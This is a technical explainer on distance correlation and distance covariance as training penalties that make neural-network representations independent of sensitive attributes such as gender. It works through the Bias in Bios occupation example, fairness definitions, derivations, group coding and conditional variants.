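# Distance correlation as a training penalty for representations independent of sensitive attributes

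## What it means for a representation to be independent of a sensitive attribute

Distance correlation uses the distances between samples to measure how strongly two sets of variables depend on each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a whole population, it is zero only when the two sets are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. Since about 2020, machine-learning researchers have also used it as a training penalty, adding it to the error that a neural network minimises. Training then favours internal vectors that depend little on a property that should stay hidden. In fairness research, that property is a sensitive attribute such as gender, ethnicity or age.

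### Predicting an occupation from a biography

Recruiters search online profiles with software that has to identify each person's occupation. To study this task, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. Each biography opens with a sentence like "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers removed that sentence, so a classifier has to predict *nurse* from the rest, which mentions a degree, some years in weight-loss surgery and patient support.

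The class, Y, is occupation, and the sensitive attribute, Z, is gender. People with the same value of Z form a group. De-Arteaga and colleagues took gender from the pronouns, which gave them two groups. They concede that this leaves out people who fit neither.

A neural network for the task has two parts. The encoder, g, turns a biography X into the representation R = g(X), a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The head, f, takes only R as input and outputs a probability for each of the 28 occupations. The prediction, Ŷ, is the most probable occupation. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what the coordinates of R stand for.

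At each training step, the algorithm draws a new mini-batch of n biographies and passes them through the encoder and head. The prediction loss is the average error of the predicted probabilities against the true occupations in the batch. The algorithm then computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each parameter of the network moved slightly, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

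Classifiers trained with this loss can produce results that differ by gender, even though the loss doesn't include gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained several classifiers, including a simple one that uses the list of words in each biography. It correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it identified correctly, so a recruiter who relied on it would choose from a pool with a smaller share of women than the data.

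### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

The obvious remedy, removing the names and pronouns available to that classifier, is often not enough because other features also encode the sensitive attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, discuss this remedy as "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for this reason. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, cite the classic example of redlining, where address is a proxy for ethnicity, so a decision rule that uses address discriminates by ethnicity even if ethnicity is not an input.

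De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this remedy by deleting first names and eleven words such as *she*, *his* and *mrs* from the biographies. They then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, using 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations. This balance meant that occupation gave no clue to gender and guessing would have scored 50%. The word-list classifier scored 65.5% and a neural network 68.2%. Much of the signal came from words like *women*, *husband* and *mother*, but so many words correlate with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible. The researchers compare this to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal gender.

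Deletion narrowed the gaps between women and men and left overall accuracy about the same, though the gap remained very large for some occupations.

The 68.2% describes the text, so an encoder trained only to predict occupations could pick up gender from it but might not. Two findings suggest that it often does. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the pronouns, their occupation network put more weight on the word *women*. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how face recognition networks produce vectors that encode gender and ethnicity, although nobody trained them to predict either. This is usually called leakage, and it is measured by how well a classifier trained afterwards can predict the sensitive attribute from the representation.

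### Fair predictions and fair representations

Two definitions of fairness between groups dominate this literature. Demographic parity requires that the prediction be independent of the sensitive attribute, Ŷ ⊥ Z. Written out for every class y and every group z:

$$P(\hat Y = y \mid Z = z) = P(\hat Y = y)$$

In the example, the network must label equal shares of women and men as *surgeon*, and likewise for the other 27 occupations.

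Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires the same thing only among people who truly belong to the same class, Ŷ ⊥ Z | Y:

$$P(\hat Y = \hat y \mid Y = y, Z = z) = P(\hat Y = \hat y \mid Y = y)$$

for every predicted class ŷ, true class y and group z. Among actual surgeons, the network must recognise women as often as men, so the gap between 71% and 54.5% is a direct violation. Among actual nurses, it must mistake men for surgeons as often as it mistakes women for surgeons.

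A classifier can satisfy one definition and violate another. In the biographies, the share of women differs between occupations, so a network that predicted every occupation correctly would satisfy equalised odds but violate demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues criticise demographic parity for ruling out the perfect predictor in such cases. They add that it can also permit plainly unfair decisions, since a lender may accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group.

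Both definitions concern predictions, and *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sets out a counterpart of each for the representation. Marginal independence, R ⊥ Z, means that women's vectors and men's vectors have the same distribution over the whole population. Conditional independence, R ⊥ Z | Y, means that they have the same distribution within every occupation, so female surgeons' vectors are distributed like male surgeons' vectors.

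The conditions on R are the stronger ones. Take any head f and any class y, and let A be the set of vectors that f labels y. Under marginal independence,

$$P(\hat Y = y \mid Z = z) = P(R \in A \mid Z = z) = P(R \in A) = P(\hat Y = y)$$

which is demographic parity. Nothing in the argument depends on which head it is, how anyone trained it, or what it predicts. Conditioning every term on Y gives the matching result, that conditional independence implies equalised odds for predictions of that same Y. The one proviso is that the head must take no input except R. A head that also received the person's first name would fall outside the argument.

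Predictions can be independent of a sensitive attribute even when the representation is not. Suppose that one coordinate of the representation R records gender and the prediction head gives that coordinate zero weight. The predictions may then satisfy demographic parity exactly, even though R fully determines gender.

Whether that matters depends on who uses R next. Constraining the predictions may be enough if the encoder and head always stay together, but often they do not. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) imagine a data owner who sells representations to outside firms, each of which trains its own classifier on them. Some firms care only about accuracy, and others may want to discriminate. The owner cannot control how the firms train their classifiers and can only change the representations. Shi and colleagues point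 out that even within one company, a team may keep the encoder and retrain the head, and the new head can use any gender information the old one ignored.

### The penalised objective

Exact independence is rarely within reach of a trained network, so researchers reduce dependence instead, and trade it off against accuracy. The general form of the objective is

$$\min_{g,\,f}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, f(R))\big] \;+\; \lambda\, D(R, Z), \qquad R = g(X)$$

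Here ℓ is the prediction loss on one biography, D is a measure of dependence, and λ is the penalty weight, which sets how heavily dependence is penalized relative to prediction loss. Replacing D(R, Z) with a weighted average of the dependence within each class changes the target from marginal to conditional independence. Lee and colleagues use the same form with predictions in place of R.

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. If the penalty were the only loss, an encoder could trivially minimize it by mapping every biography to the same vector. That vector would contain no information about gender, but, as Shi and colleagues note, it would also be useless for the task. The prediction loss rules out this encoder, provided λ is not too large.

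Z enters the formula only through D. Training therefore requires the gender of each person in the data, but the finished network does not take gender as an input. Lee and colleagues see this as an advantage in regulated settings such as insurance in the European Union, where the law forbids using gender as an input when setting prices. However, a firm that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity cannot compute the penalty for ethnicity.

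D also differs from the prediction loss because it is a property of the whole mini-batch. Each biography has its own prediction loss, and the batch loss is the average of these. Dependence can't be measured from a single biography, which has only one vector and one gender. The value of D therefore depends on which biographies are in the batch.

The penalty must detect nonlinear dependence, which ordinary (Pearson) correlation can miss. Suppose that one coordinate of R is 0 for every man, and +1 or −1 with equal probability for women. Its average is 0 in both groups, so its correlation with gender is 0. A penalty on Pearson correlation therefore would not discourage the encoder from producing this coordinate, even though a head could recover gender without error from its absolute value, which a neural network can easily compute.

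The measure must also be computable from the samples in a mini-batch. Mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, captures every kind of dependence, but its formula requires probability distributions that are unknown in practice. Kasieczka and Shih observe in *DisCo Fever* (2020) that mutual information is difficult to compute directly from samples without sorting them into bins.

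Finally, the measure needs a gradient with respect to R, which describes how D changes when each vector moves slightly. Binning gives no useful gradient, because a small move within a bin changes no count. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the encoder's parameters. The gradient with respect to the head's parameters is zero, because they don't affect R.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists several measures in use, including the difference between the groups' average predictions, the maximum mean discrepancy and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). The last two compare samples through a similarity function, or kernel. Shi and colleagues prefer distance covariance, the unnormalised form of distance correlation, because it is computed from pairwise distances and does not require modelling a density, training a second network or choosing a kernel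 width.

### From a test of independence to a training penalty

*Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced distance correlation to test whether two random vectors are independent. Some classical tests did not apply when the vectors had more dimensions than there were samples, and rank-based tests missed relationships that rise and then fall. Distance correlation works for two vectors of any dimensions, equal or not, and requires only that both have finite means.

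Particle physicists were early to use distance correlation as a training penalty. At the Large Hadron Collider, classifiers distinguish jets (sprays of particles) produced by W bosons from the far more common background jets. Physicists then estimate the background at one mass from the background at neighbouring masses, which fails if the classifier creates an artificial bump in the mass distribution. Leaving mass out of the inputs may not be enough, because other inputs correlate with it, as in the pronoun example. Kasieczka and Shih therefore added λ times the squared distance correlation between the classifier's output and the jet's mass to the training loss. They computed it over background jets only, which in fairness terms means they required independence within one class. The result matched the best existing method, which trains the classifier against a second network that learns to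 predict the mass. Their method needed only one extra setting, rather than a second network and careful tuning of the two against each other.

*NoPeek* (Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues, 2020) applied distance correlation to privacy in split learning, where a client, such as a hospital, runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting vectors to a server that runs the rest. Someone at the server could try to reconstruct the original images from those vectors, so *NoPeek* penalizes the distance correlation between the vectors and the raw inputs. A useful vector cannot be fully independent of the input, because a vector computed from the input is independent of it only if it is constant. When the variable to hide is gender, a representation can be independent of it and still carry information about the input.

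Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Representation Learning*, describe themselves as the first to use distance covariance in fair representation learning, with demographic parity as the goal. Their formula differs from the 2007 one in that it integrates the squared gap between probability densities, without the weighting that Székely and colleagues apply to the densities' Fourier transforms. It also relies on an encoder that outputs a normal distribution for each person instead of a single vector. According to Huang and Liu (2024), in *Bridging Fairness Gaps*, another 2022 paper, by Guo and colleagues, used the sample formula. Huang and Liu themselves penalised the predictions and added a conditional version of the statistic to target equalised odds.

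In 2025, Shi and colleagues moved the penalty back to the representation, in both marginal and conditional form, and studied what happens when someone replaces the head. That same year, Lee and colleagues kept the penalty on predictions and extended it to several sensitive attributes at once, including continuous ones such as age. Researchers also still use alternatives to distance correlation. Öztürk and colleagues remove gender from stored face vectors by training against a classifier, and *FairSplit* (2026) uses HSIC, which is closely related to distance covariance. *FairSplit* proves that the demographic-parity gap is at most a constant times the square root of the HSIC between a predictor's output and the sensitive attribute. The constant grows as the smallest groups become rarer.

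## How distance covariance and distance correlation are defined

Two variables are independent when their joint distribution equals the product of their separate distributions. Distance covariance measures how far the joint distribution of R and Z is from that product. It has two equivalent formulas, one that shows why a value of zero means independence and another that contains only distances between people, so a program can estimate it from data.

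### A gap between characteristic functions

Székely and colleagues defined distance covariance with characteristic functions, which describe a distribution through averages of waves. The characteristic function of R is

$$\varphi_R(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{i\langle t, R\rangle}\big] = \mathbb{E}[\cos\langle t,R\rangle] + i\,\mathbb{E}[\sin\langle t,R\rangle]$$

where t is a vector with as many coordinates as R, and ⟨t, R⟩ is their scalar product. A longer t gives a faster wave. Every distribution has a characteristic function, and no two distributions share one. For instance, the normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4 have the characteristic functions $e^{-t^2/2}$ and $e^{-2t^2}$. At t = 1 these equal 0.61 and 0.14, although the two means are the same.

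The joint characteristic function, $\varphi_{R,Z}(t,s) = \mathbb{E}[e^{i\langle t,R\rangle + i\langle s,Z\rangle}]$, equals the product $\varphi_R(t)\,\varphi_Z(s)$ at every t and s exactly when R and Z are independent. Distance covariance is a weighted total of the squared gap between them:

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(R,Z) = \int\!\!\int \frac{\big|\varphi_{R,Z}(t,s)-\varphi_R(t)\,\varphi_Z(s)\big|^2}{c_d\,c_m\,|t|^{d+1}\,|s|^{m+1}}\;dt\,ds, \qquad c_k=\frac{\pi^{(k+1)/2}}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{k+1}{2}\right)}$$

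R has d coordinates and Z has m. The bars around t and s stand for Euclidean length, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a variable with one coordinate, the constant is π.

If R and Z are independent, the gap is zero everywhere, so the integral is zero. If they are dependent, the gap is nonzero at some point (t, s). *A Basic Treatment of the Distance Covariance* (2022) shows that the integral must then be positive. Characteristic functions are continuous, so the gap is also nonzero throughout a small region around that point. Since the weight is positive everywhere, this region alone makes the integral positive.

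The weights grow without limit as t or s approaches zero. Székely and colleagues considered using weights with a finite total instead, but rejected them because the result would depend on the units. As both variables shrink by the same factor, a correlation built on such weights approaches the squared Pearson correlation. A change of units could therefore bring the score arbitrarily close to zero for two dependent variables whose Pearson correlation is zero. The weights above avoid this problem.

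The integral is finite whenever R and Z have finite first moments, meaning that the average lengths $\mathbb{E}|R|$ and $\mathbb{E}|Z|$ are finite. Székely and colleagues prove this by showing that dCov² is at most $\mathbb{E}|R-R'|\;\mathbb{E}|Z-Z'|$, where R′ and Z′ belong to a second person drawn independently from the same population.

### An average of products of distances

Nobody would want to evaluate that integral at every training step, since R may have hundreds of coordinates. Fortunately, the weights also make the integral collapse into distances, because of the identity

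$$\int \frac{1-\cos\langle t,x\rangle}{|t|^{d+1}}\,dt = c_d\,|x|$$

Expanding the squared gap produces averages of products of cosines, such as $\cos\langle t,R-R'\rangle\cos\langle s,Z-Z'\rangle$. The identity turns each cosine into a distance, and the constants cancel. With a third independent person, (R″, Z″), the result is

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(R,Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[|R-R'|\,|Z-Z'|\big] + \mathbb{E}|R-R'|\;\mathbb{E}|Z-Z'| - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[|R-R'|\,|Z-Z''|\big]$$

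The expectation $\mathbb{E}[|R-R'||Z-Z'|]$ takes both distances from the same pair of people. It is large when people who differ more in $Z$ also tend to have vectors that are farther apart. If $R$ and $Z$ are independent, it equals $\mathbb{E}|R-R'|\,\mathbb{E}|Z-Z'|$, and so does the expectation that involves the third person. The total is then zero, because it adds this product twice and subtracts it twice.

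The third person is necessary because a simpler formula, the ordinary covariance between the two distances, $\mathbb{E}[|R-R'||Z-Z'|] - \mathbb{E}|R-R'|\,\mathbb{E}|Z-Z'|$, can be zero even when the two variables are dependent. *Distance covariance in metric spaces* (Lyons, 2013) gives an example of this that Székely had pointed out.

The distance formula requires slightly more than the integral does. The average of a product of two distances can be infinite even when the average of each distance is finite, so Székely and Rizzo (2009), in *Brownian distance covariance*, assume finite second moments, meaning finite averages of |R|² and |Z|². Lyons removes this requirement by centring the distances before multiplying them. From the distance between two people, Lyons subtracts each person's average distance to the population and adds back the overall average:

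$$\delta_R(R,R') = |R-R'| - a(R) - a(R') + \mathbb{E}|R-R'|, \qquad a(r)=\mathbb{E}|r-R'|$$

The function $\delta_Z$ is defined in the same way, and dCov² is the expectation of $\delta_R(R,R')\,\delta_Z(Z,Z')$, which exists if $R$ and $Z$ have finite first moments. The usual sample estimate applies the same centring to a matrix of distances.

These conditions are not very restrictive for a neural network. A code for gender takes only a few values, and Shi and colleagues clip every coordinate of the representation to between −10 and 10, so every moment is finite.

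Székely and Rizzo also found a third description, which helps explain why the measure responds to nonlinear dependence. If W and W′ are random, jagged functions (paths of Brownian motion) with the right scale, dCov² is the average, over all such functions, of the squared ordinary covariance between W(R) and W′(Z). Even when R and Z are uncorrelated, a relationship between them will make this covariance nonzero for some of the functions.

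### Distance variance, distance correlation and their range

The distance variance of R is its distance covariance with itself, dVar²(R) = dCov²(R, R). It is zero only if R is constant. Distance correlation divides by the distance variances, much as Pearson correlation divides by standard deviations:

$$\mathrm{dCor}^2(R,Z) = \frac{\mathrm{dCov}^2(R,Z)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dVar}^2(R)\;\mathrm{dVar}^2(Z)}}$$

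If either distance variance is zero, dCor² is zero by convention. Otherwise it lies between 0 and 1. The upper bound holds because dCov² is an average product of centred distances, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality cannot exceed the square root in the denominator.

Lyons shows that distance correlation equals 1 only when the distances in R are proportional to the distances in Z, so that R is a shifted, rotated and rescaled copy of Z. A representation can therefore reveal gender completely and still score well below 1. For instance, the coordinate from the earlier example of nonlinear dependence is 0 for every man and +1 or −1 with equal probability for women. With equal numbers of women and men, dCov² is 0.125, dVar²(R) is 0.3125 and dVar²(Z) is 0.25, so dCor² is 0.45.

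Shifting, rotating or reflecting the vectors leaves all distances unchanged, so it affects none of these quantities. Multiplying every vector R by a number b multiplies dCov² by |b| and dVar²(R) by b², so dCor² stays the same. If dCov² is the penalty, an encoder can halve it by halving its vectors, and a linear head can compensate by doubling its weights. The representation still carries exactly the same information about gender. dCor² prevents this by dividing by the distance variances.

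Stretching a single coordinate of R can still lower dCor², because it changes the proportions between distances. Suppose one coordinate of R records gender and another contains noise unrelated to gender. As the noise coordinate grows, it dominates the distances and dCor² approaches zero, yet a prediction head can still recover gender from the first coordinate. Székely and Rizzo describe a version that first standardises the vectors with their covariance matrix, so stretching a coordinate doesn't change the result.

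Papers differ on whether they report the squared value. Székely and colleagues call the square roots, dCov and dCor, distance covariance and distance correlation. Shi and colleagues write DC for the squared covariance, and Lyons writes dcov for the squared covariance and dCov for its root. A reported distance correlation of 0.2 can therefore mean that dCor² is 0.2 or 0.04. Lyons also divides by the product of the mean distances, $\mathbb{E}|R-R'|\,\mathbb{E}|Z-Z'|$, which gives a smaller ratio unless both variables take only two values.

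Székely and colleagues derive an exact formula relating dCor to the Pearson correlation when two variables are jointly normal. At a Pearson correlation of 0.5, it gives dCor² = 0.21, or dCor = 0.45. For jointly normal variables, dCor is always between about 0.89 and 1 times the absolute Pearson correlation.

### Two groups

When the sensitive attribute has two values, distance covariance reduces to a comparison of the two groups' vectors. Z is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, p is the share of people with Z = 1, and q = 1 − p is the share with Z = 0. The average distance between vectors is $a_{11}$ for two people from group 1, $a_{00}$ for two people from group 0, and $a_{10}$ for one person from each.

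The distance |Z − Z′| is 1 if two people belong to different groups and 0 otherwise. A random pair is mixed with probability 2pq, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|R-R'||Z-Z'|\big] = 2pq\,a_{10}$$

The mean distance in Z is therefore 2pq, and the mean distance in R averages over all kinds of pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}|R-R'|\;\mathbb{E}|Z-Z'| = 2pq\,\big(p^2a_{11}+q^2a_{00}+2pq\,a_{10}\big)$$

The expectation with a third person depends on the group of the person whose R and Z appear in it. With probability p, this person is in group 1. The chance that Z″ differs is then q, and the mean distance to R′ is $p\,a_{11}+q\,a_{10}$. With probability q, the person is in group 0, the chance that Z″ differs is p, and the mean distance to R′ is $q\,a_{00}+p\,a_{10}$. Adding the two cases gives

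$$\mathbb{E}\big[|R-R'||Z-Z''|\big] = pq\,\big(p\,a_{11}+q\,a_{00}+a_{10}\big)$$

These expressions go into the distance formula, where the terms containing $a_{10}$ alone cancel. Since p² − p = −pq and q² − q = −pq, what remains is

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(R,Z) = 2p^2q^2\,\big(2a_{10}-a_{11}-a_{00}\big) = 2p^2q^2\,\mathcal{E}$$

The quantity in brackets, $\mathcal{E}$, is the energy distance between the groups, which is twice the mean distance between points in different groups minus the mean distances within each group. Lyons gives the case of two groups of equal size, where dCov² is one-eighth of the energy distance. *Universally Consistent K-Sample Tests via Dependence Measures* (2019) proves the corresponding result for samples.

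Energy distance is never negative. Lyons illustrates this with an old puzzle about equal numbers of red and blue points, where the task is to prove that the distances between points of opposite colours add up to at least as much as the distances between points of the same colour, counting every ordered pair. The energy distance is the difference between these two totals, with averages in place of sums. It is zero only if the two groups' vectors have the same distribution. *Estimating Feature-Label Dependence Using Gini Distance Statistics* (2019) points out that this follows from writing the energy distance as a weighted integral of the squared gap between the groups' characteristic functions.

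The same identity gives the distance variance of Z. Setting R = Z puts everyone in group 1 at the point 1 and everyone in group 0 at the point 0. The energy distance between these points is 2, so dVar²(Z) = 4p²q². Dividing by the distance variances then gives

$$\mathrm{dCor}^2(R,Z) = \frac{pq\;\mathcal{E}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dVar}^2(R)}}$$

Both formulas contain the group shares, so the same difference between two groups produces a smaller penalty when one of them is rare:

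| Share of the smaller group | Factor in dCov², 2p²q² | Compared with equal groups | Factor in dCor², pq | Compared with equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1250 | 100% | 0.2500 | 100% |
| 30% | 0.0882 | 71% | 0.2100 | 84% |
| 20% | 0.0512 | 41% | 0.1600 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.0162 | 13% | 0.0900 | 36% |
| 5% | 0.0045 | 3.6% | 0.0475 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.2% | 0.0099 | 4% |

At a share of 5%, the dCov² penalty is about 28 times weaker than with equal groups, although the vectors of the two groups differ just as much. Normalisation reduces this to a factor of about 5. (The reduction is approximate because dVar²(R) also depends on the mix of groups, though only slightly when their vectors are similar.)

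Imbalance like this is common within occupations. In the biography test data, 14.6% of surgeons are women, so the factor 2p²q² in dCov² is 0.031, a quarter of its value in an evenly divided occupation. A fixed penalty weight λ therefore constrains the encoder less in occupations where one group is scarce. Dividing dCov² by 2p²q² gives the energy distance, which measures the difference between groups on a scale comparable across occupations.

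### Equal means and different spreads

A simple test of the measure uses a representation with one coordinate, normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups but with variance 1 in one group and 4 in the other. As in the earlier example, the Pearson correlation with gender is zero because the means are equal.

The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs. A normal variable with mean 0 and variance σ² has a mean absolute value of σ√(2/π). The three mean distances follow:

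- Two people from the narrow group differ by a variable with variance 2, so their mean distance is 1.128.
- Two people from the wide group differ by a variable with variance 8, so their mean distance is 2.257.
- One person from each group differ by a variable with variance 5, so their mean distance is 1.784.

The energy distance is 2 × 1.784 − 1.128 − 2.257 = 0.183. For comparison, two normal distributions with variance 1 have about the same energy distance when their means are 0.57 apart.

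*Hypothesis testing using pairwise distances and associated kernels (with Appendix)* (2012) notes that, with one coordinate, the energy distance is twice the Cramér–von Mises distance, which is the area under the squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions. The wide group has more people at both extremes, so its cumulative curve lies above the other on the left and below it on the right. The signed differences cancel, which is why the means agree, but the squared differences add up to a positive area.

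If the groups are equally large, dCov² is 0.023 and dCor² is about 0.05. Even with values this small, a classifier could classify 66% of people correctly by assigning everyone with an absolute value above 1.36 to the wide group.

If the distances were squared, the energy distance would be zero despite the difference between the groups. The mean squared distances are 2 and 8 within the groups and 5 between them, which gives 2 × 5 − 2 − 8 = 0. In general, squaring the distances turns the energy distance into twice the squared distance between the group means, so the penalty would not measure any other difference between the groups. Omitting the square root when computing Euclidean distances causes this error. Székely and colleagues show that zero distance correlation still implies independence when the distances are raised to any power between 0 and 2, but at a power of 2, the distance correlation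 between two single-coordinate variables becomes the absolute Pearson correlation.

Lyons proves that a distance covariance of zero guarantees independence only for distances with a property called strong negative type. Euclidean distance has it, but Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate, does not. Suppose half the women have the vector (0, 0) and half have (1, 1), while half the men have (0, 1) and half have (1, 0). Gender is independent of each coordinate alone, but the two together determine it. The Manhattan distance between a woman and a man is always 1. Within each group, it is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so it also averages 1, and the energy distance is zero. With Euclidean distance, the distance between a woman and a man is still 1, but the average within each group is only 0.707, so the energy distance is 0.586.

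### How to code the sensitive attribute

Z enters the formula only through the distances between people's codes, so choosing the codes means deciding how much any two people differ. The choice hardly matters when there are only two groups. Coding them as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 doubles both the distance between them and dCov², which halving λ offsets, and leaves dCor² unchanged.

With three or more unordered groups, the code should make every pair of groups equally far apart. One-hot vectors have one coordinate per group, set to 1 for the person's own group and 0 elsewhere, so any two groups are √2 apart. Lyons describes an equivalent arrangement in which the categories are the corners of a simplex (the generalisation of an equilateral triangle) with edges of length 1.

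Integer codes for ethnicity impose an order and spacing that do not exist. Numbering three groups 1, 2 and 3 puts group 3 twice as far from group 1 as group 2 is. Zero dCov² still corresponds to independence, because each group has a different number. But when there is some dependence, the size of the penalty depends on the arbitrary numbering. Suppose the three groups are equally large, two have identically distributed vectors, and the third is at energy distance $\mathcal{E}$ from both. If the third group is numbered 1 or 3, dCov² is $0.123\,\mathcal{E}$. If it is numbered 2, dCov² is $0.049\,\mathcal{E}$, so renumbering the groups alone changes the penalty by a factor of 2.5. Distance correlation changes by the same factor, since neither distance variance depends on which group has which number. If ethnicity is one-hot encoded instead, dCov² is $0.105\,\mathcal{E}$ whichever group differs.

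One-hot coding treats the groups symmetrically, but it doesn't remove the effect of their sizes. For groups with shares π₁, …, π_k, the algebra of the two-group case extends to

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(R,Z) = \sqrt{2}\,\sum_{s<t} \pi_s\,\pi_t\,\Big(\pi_s+\pi_t-\sum_{l}\pi_l^2\Big)\,\mathcal{E}_{st}$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{st}$ is the energy distance between groups s and t. All pairs count equally if the groups are equally large. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, the coefficients before the factor √2 are 0.079 for the two largest groups, 0.014 for the largest and the smallest, and −0.002 for the two smaller groups. The negative sign means that dCov² falls slightly if the two smaller groups move apart while each keeps its energy distance from the largest. The total still can't be negative, and it is zero only when all three groups have the same distribution. Before that point, however, most of the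 pressure goes into making the two largest groups alike.

Age, by contrast, should enter as a number because its order and spacing are meaningful. A 30-year-old is then closer to a 31-year-old than to an 80-year-old, whereas one-hot vectors for each year of age would make both pairs equally far apart. Recording age in months instead of years multiplies dCov² by 12 but doesn't change dCor², which is normalised.

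Researchers often divide age into groups instead. On a dataset of bank customers, Shi and colleagues code age by whether a person is at least 25. The two-group formula then applies, but the penalty can achieve less, because a representation could be fully independent of that code and still distinguish customers aged 30 from those aged 70.

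## Which independence to ask for: overall, within each class, or across several attributes

A designer can compute distance covariance over the whole dataset or separately within each class, and can compare the representation with one sensitive attribute or with several together. These choices determine which information the encoder has to remove.

### Overall or within each class

Suppose the data contain 100 women and 100 men, and the only classes are *surgeon* and *other*. Thirty of the women and 60 of the men are surgeons. The table compares a perfect predictor with one that achieves demographic parity by labelling 45 people in each group as surgeons, with as few errors as possible.

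| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Actual surgeons | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| **Perfect predictor:** labelled surgeon | 30 | 60 |
| Surgeons it recognises | 30 of 30 (100%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Others it mislabels | 0 of 70 (0%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| **Parity predictor:** labelled surgeon | 45 | 45 |
| Surgeons it recognises | 30 of 30 (100%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Others it mislabels | 15 of 70 (21%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

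The perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity by 30 percentage points. The parity predictor violates equalised odds and makes 30 errors in 200 predictions. Replacing 45 with another number between 30 and 60 leaves the total unchanged, because each error removed in one group adds one in the other.

The same conflict appears in the representation. Let R be a single coordinate equal to 1 for surgeons and 0 for everyone else. R is constant within each class, so a conditional penalty is zero. Over the whole population, however, dCov² is 0.0225 and dCor² is 0.09, so a marginal penalty is positive even though R contains only the correct answer.

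With two classes, no useful representation can satisfy both conditions if the groups have different shares of surgeons. Let $b_z$ be the share in group z. If R is independent of Z within each class, then for any set A of vectors

$$P(R\in A\mid Z=z) = P(R\in A\mid Y=0) + b_z\big[P(R\in A\mid Y=1)-P(R\in A\mid Y=0)\big]$$

Marginal independence requires the left side to be the same for both groups. Since $b_z$ differs, the bracket must be zero for every A, so surgeons' vectors have the same distribution as everyone else's. With more classes, R may still carry some information about occupation, for instance by separating only sets of occupations that are equally common among women and men.

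The main argument for conditional independence is that it allows accurate prediction. Its weakness is that it takes the labels as given. If the labels record past decisions, such as which applicants a lender approved, they also reflect any discrimination in those decisions, and a conditional penalty does not remove it.

Conditional independence also hides less about the sensitive attribute. In the example, someone who sees only R can guess *man* for every surgeon and *woman* for everyone else, and will be right about 130 of the 200 people, or 65%. The marginal condition is appropriate if the purpose is to keep gender out of vectors that other firms will use for other predictions. Lee and colleagues chose demographic parity because it is easy to explain to the people affected and simple to implement.

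Huang and Liu trained classifiers on six tasks with photographs of faces, using either a marginal or a conditional penalty on the predictions. The conditional penalty gave the smaller equalised-odds gap on all six tasks, while each penalty gave the smaller demographic-parity gap on three. When the task was to predict whether annotators had called a celebrity attractive, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the conditional penalty cut the equalised-odds gap from 20.5 to 0.3 points, but the demographic-parity gap only from 39.7 to 24.4. The marginal penalty cut the demographic-parity gap to 24.1, so a marginal penalty of moderate strength can leave most of a large gap in place.

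### Conditioning with a kernel

To measure dependence within classes, Huang and Liu use a statistic from *Conditional distance correlation* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2015). For each sample u in the mini-batch, it computes a distance covariance in which samples count more if their labels are close to u's label. The weights come from a Gaussian kernel:

$$K_{iu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,h}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|Y_i-Y_u|^2}{2h^2}\Big), \qquad w_{iu} = \frac{K_{iu}}{\sum_j K_{ju}}$$

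Writing $a_{ij}$ for the distance between $R_i$ and $R_j$, and $b_{ij}$ for the distance between $Z_i$ and $Z_j$, the distance covariance around u is

$$D_u = \sum_{i,j} w_{iu}w_{ju}\,a_{ij}b_{ij} + \Big(\sum_{i,j} w_{iu}w_{ju}\,a_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i,j} w_{iu}w_{ju}\,b_{ij}\Big) - 2\sum_{i,j,l} w_{iu}w_{ju}w_{lu}\,a_{ij}b_{il}$$

This is the distance formula of the previous section with weighted averages in place of expectations. The penalty combines the values for all n samples:

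$$S_n = \frac{12}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} K_{iu}\Big)^{4} D_u$$

The fourth power is there for computational convenience, since it cancels the denominators of the weights. (Huang and Liu also print a matrix version for fast computation, but it adds the three terms. Their own definition requires subtracting the last one twice, as above.)

The bandwidth h determines how close two labels must be. Huang and Liu use Silverman's rule, a standard formula from density estimation, in the form

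$$h = \Big(\frac{n(r+2)}{4}\Big)^{-1/(r+4)}$$

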